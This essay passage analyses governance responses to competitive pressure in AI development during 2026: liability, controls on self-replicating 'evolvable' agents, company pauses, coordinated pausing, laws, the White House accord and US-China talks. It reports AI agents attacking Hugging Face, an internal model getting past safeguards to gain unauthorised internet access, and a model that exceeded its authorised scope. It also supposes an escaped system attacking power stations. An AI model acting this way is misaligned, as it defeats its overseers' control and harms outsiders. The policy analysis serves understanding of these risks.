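Legal liability also works on the third step, by making the owner of a ruthless system pay for the damage it causes. Bankruptcy limits how much an owner can be made to pay, which is why the small company in the earlier example could profit from a system that caused a $30 million scandal in one quarter out of 20. If the law required that company to insure itself for the full amount, a fair premium would be $1.5 million a quarter, more than the extra $1 million the system earned. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the system before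 covering it. A competitor could still undercut insured firms by operating where the law didn't require insurance.

A White House task force is examining whether current liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a federal law under which a company would remain liable for harm even if it had followed every safety rule, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language account of his plan from UA.News. That would give companies a reason to look for dangers the rules had missed.

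Liability is much less useful against the last two steps. A lawsuit works only if a court can make the owner pay, so it can't help people who have already lost their influence over the courts. The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't deter owners from risking a disaster that would leave nobody alive to bring one.

### Controlling which systems can reproduce

Müller and colleagues want governments to regulate evolvable AI immediately, before the danger becomes obvious, and they favour central control over how AI systems replicate. Rana and Singh say that regulators taking this approach might control replication, control heredity and reshape selection. Control over heredity would extend to the changes one version passes on to the next, so Müller and colleagues suggest treating fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters (small add-ons that alter a model's behaviour) as genetic material.

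Such control would keep AI in a breeder scenario and break the second step, because competition alone would no longer decide which versions spread. But Müller and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it, so competitors could gain by loosening control. A firm whose agents could copy themselves during a busy hour would serve its customers faster than one that had to apply for permission. Central control also comes too late for models whose weights are already public.

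Rana and Singh would first find out which systems need this kind of control. Their "evolvability risk assessment" examines the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist in later versions.
- It can vary, for example by rewriting its prompts, merging models or modifying itself.
- Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, benchmark scores, sales or success at evading detection.
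- It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services, robots or the workflows of an institution.

An ordinary customer-service agent may have four of these. It keeps its instructions from one day to the next, engineers revise them, it competes for customers, and it can access company records. If it cannot start new copies of itself, it still depends on people to spread. Rana and Singh are more concerned about systems like Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

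The proposed rules would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records and meet fixed conditions before release. A system could not rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a revocable digital signature, and the system would have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance. The assessment would not change incentives, but it would give warning if the first two steps were escaping human control, and the release conditions would then restrict them.

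The records would probably cost little, but the ban on unsupervised deployment would be expensive for a company that sells an agent that runs by itself. A competitor could evade the ban by having a person approve every new copy without looking. It might also divide the work among several programs, none of which had all five properties. Rana and Singh partly anticipated this by assessing the surrounding system as well as the model.

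A cruder form of central control would limit the size of AI systems. *Close the gates* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an indefinite hard limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a neural network, and another on how fast the network may run. The limits would apply equally to careful and careless developers, so neither would gain by racing beyond them. But better methods could weaken a fixed limit. If developers learned to do three times as much with the same computation each year, they could do nine times as much under the same limit after two years.

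### What companies gave up in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped a voluntary pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It made the change when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had bound only Anthropic, so keeping it could have meant falling behind competitors that had made no such pledge.

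In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). OpenAI went slightly further in a company statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it expected that the world would need to slow AI at some point. Neither text committed a company to slow down immediately, so supporting them required little sacrifice.

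OpenAI slowed down in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta's behaviour. OpenAI says it restarted the large run on 28 August, so the delay lasted only weeks. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

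OpenAI paused work a second time in September, after an internal model got past its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models and said this hurt its competitive position, but did not say by how much. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

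The shelved model fits the selection argument poorly. It disregarded its limits, which made it less likely to spread because its developer noticed and held it back. OpenAI's reasons may have been partly commercial, since few companies want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. A better test of the argument would be a model that obeyed its customers perfectly and harmed only outsiders.

Amodei called for a general slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

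Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and a limit on the pace of development, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is also the least disruptive, since evaluators can watch a training run without delaying it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk doubted that research would slow but thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public. This would protect outsiders for a while, but a company could still use its unreleased model to build a better one.

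Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work went badly. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

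ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. But METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if the company made no progress for six weeks, it would advance 77% further in a year than at its former pace. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so it offset only a modest part of the acceleration.

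Investors did not appear to punish the decision. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it became a public company. This is poor evidence that markets reward caution, because UA.News reports that on the same day a broker recommended the shares and MSCI added them to a stock index.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The ceiling would rise as safety methods improved. They did not announce a matching delay. Over these few months, rivals readily copied a measure that mainly reduced privacy, while measures that caused delays spread much less. The companies that did accept delays were also the leaders. This fits Anthropic's revised policy, since a leader can wait as long as it keeps its lead.

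### How restraint could spread

Amodei believes that competition can reward restraint, and calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives an example from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, careless developers lose scarce engineers they need to win. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is the recollection of an executive whose company benefits from the story. This pressure would also weaken as AI took over the engineers' work.

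Developers could instead agree in advance to stop together. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. None would resume until adequate precautions were in place. The developer that finds the danger would no longer fall behind its competitors by reporting it. But a developer could cheat by testing badly to avoid triggering a pause, or by continuing in secret while the others waited.

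Whether cheating pays depends on how soon others discover it. Suppose two companies each make $10 billion a quarter when both hold back. If only one races, it makes $14 billion, and if both race, the extra spending leaves each with $8 billion. A company that cheats for one quarter before its rival finds out gains $4 billion, and two quarters of both companies racing cancel the gain. If it cheats for a year, it gains $16 billion, which takes two years of both racing to cancel. Embedded evaluators could therefore make an agreement much stronger by exposing cheats early, but they would not deter a company that expected a year of secret racing to give it a permanent lead.

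The same example shows why such an agreement could be illegal. Two companies that make more money by jointly holding back look much like a cartel, and competition law makes no general exception for good intentions. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law requiring everyone to pause would avoid this problem.

Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. It would also restrict how quickly AI can improve itself and how far companies can raise its capabilities without better safeguards. For about the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. If a company trained such a model every six months, 14 days would be 8% of the interval and 60 to 90 days would be a third to a half.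 The longer wait could put a company far behind a rival that ignored it, which is why Amodei wants the law in place before attempting it alone.

OpenAI's ceiling would be harder to apply. The company suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently. A developer might also train a model to be a much more effective agent without changing its perplexity. OpenAI does not explain what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling.

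### Laws, the accord and talks with China

Some rules are already binding. According to Business Standard, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These laws reduce the advantage of skipping a precaution, because every company they cover must take it. However, a company can comply with all three and still race its competitors, because none of them limits how fast models may improve themselves.

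The penalties also differ greatly. The EU can fine a provider of such models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If a violation let that company launch a model a week earlier, the European fine might well exceed the profit from the extra week, while the Californian fine would be a minor expense.

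President Trump has refused to slow AI down at federal level. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's reason: "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises what the accord asks of companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

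Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes the one-page accord's four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. No formal mechanism enforces the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts notes that the accord does not appear to apply to the wider AI industry.

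The accord's signatories have since set some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Deadlines make it easier to see who has broken a promise, and all the signatories are supposed to bear similar costs. But each company chooses its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one.

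Enforcement could still come from the federal government. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to recommend what role the federal government should have. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including the control and accountability of models.

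American rules cannot bind Chinese companies, and each government can point to the other as a reason not to slow down. The two countries agreed in September to set up an alert system for serious AI incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

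The talks could still reduce the danger. A warning that an escaped system is attacking power stations might prevent one country from blaming the other, and less hostile competitors have less reason to neglect safety. Agreeing on the pace of development will be much harder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he wants to keep export restrictions on advanced chips. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China. Whatever Amodei's motives, a country that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind.

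### The danger of central control

A body that decides which AI systems may exist would hold great power. It could approve its allies' systems and reject their competitors', and its mistakes would affect every lineage at once. If a single government or company controlled all the obedient machines, it might need other people as little as ruthless machines would, so central control could stop the competition and still leave most people without leverage.

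A more immediate version of this objection is that established AI companies want rules that keep out competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy, known as regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned companies against using safety to obtain such rules. The suspicion has some basis, since a laboratory with thousands of employees can afford audits that would ruin a start-up. But some critics have interests of their own. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, which would reduce orders for his chips.

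Supporters can reply that the power to refuse an AI system is less dangerous than the power to build one. Nuclear inspectors can expose a secret weapons programme without having bombs. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and those supervisors cannot lend the bank's money. His plan would divide the power further by letting licensed private bodies run tests and states pass stricter laws. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier, but the regulator would decide where that line falls, so small companies cannot yet tell whether they would be exempt.

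The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture on other grounds. He argues that industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI openly and mostly distrust the companies. His argument gained some support in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public and drew criticism. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

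Unrestricted competition could also concentrate power, because a race to build the most capable AI may end with one winner. The case for central control is strongest if the controller can only forbid things and must answer to courts and voters. If governments ran the laboratories, the same officials would build the most powerful systems and decide whether anyone else could, and outsiders would find it very hard to stop them.
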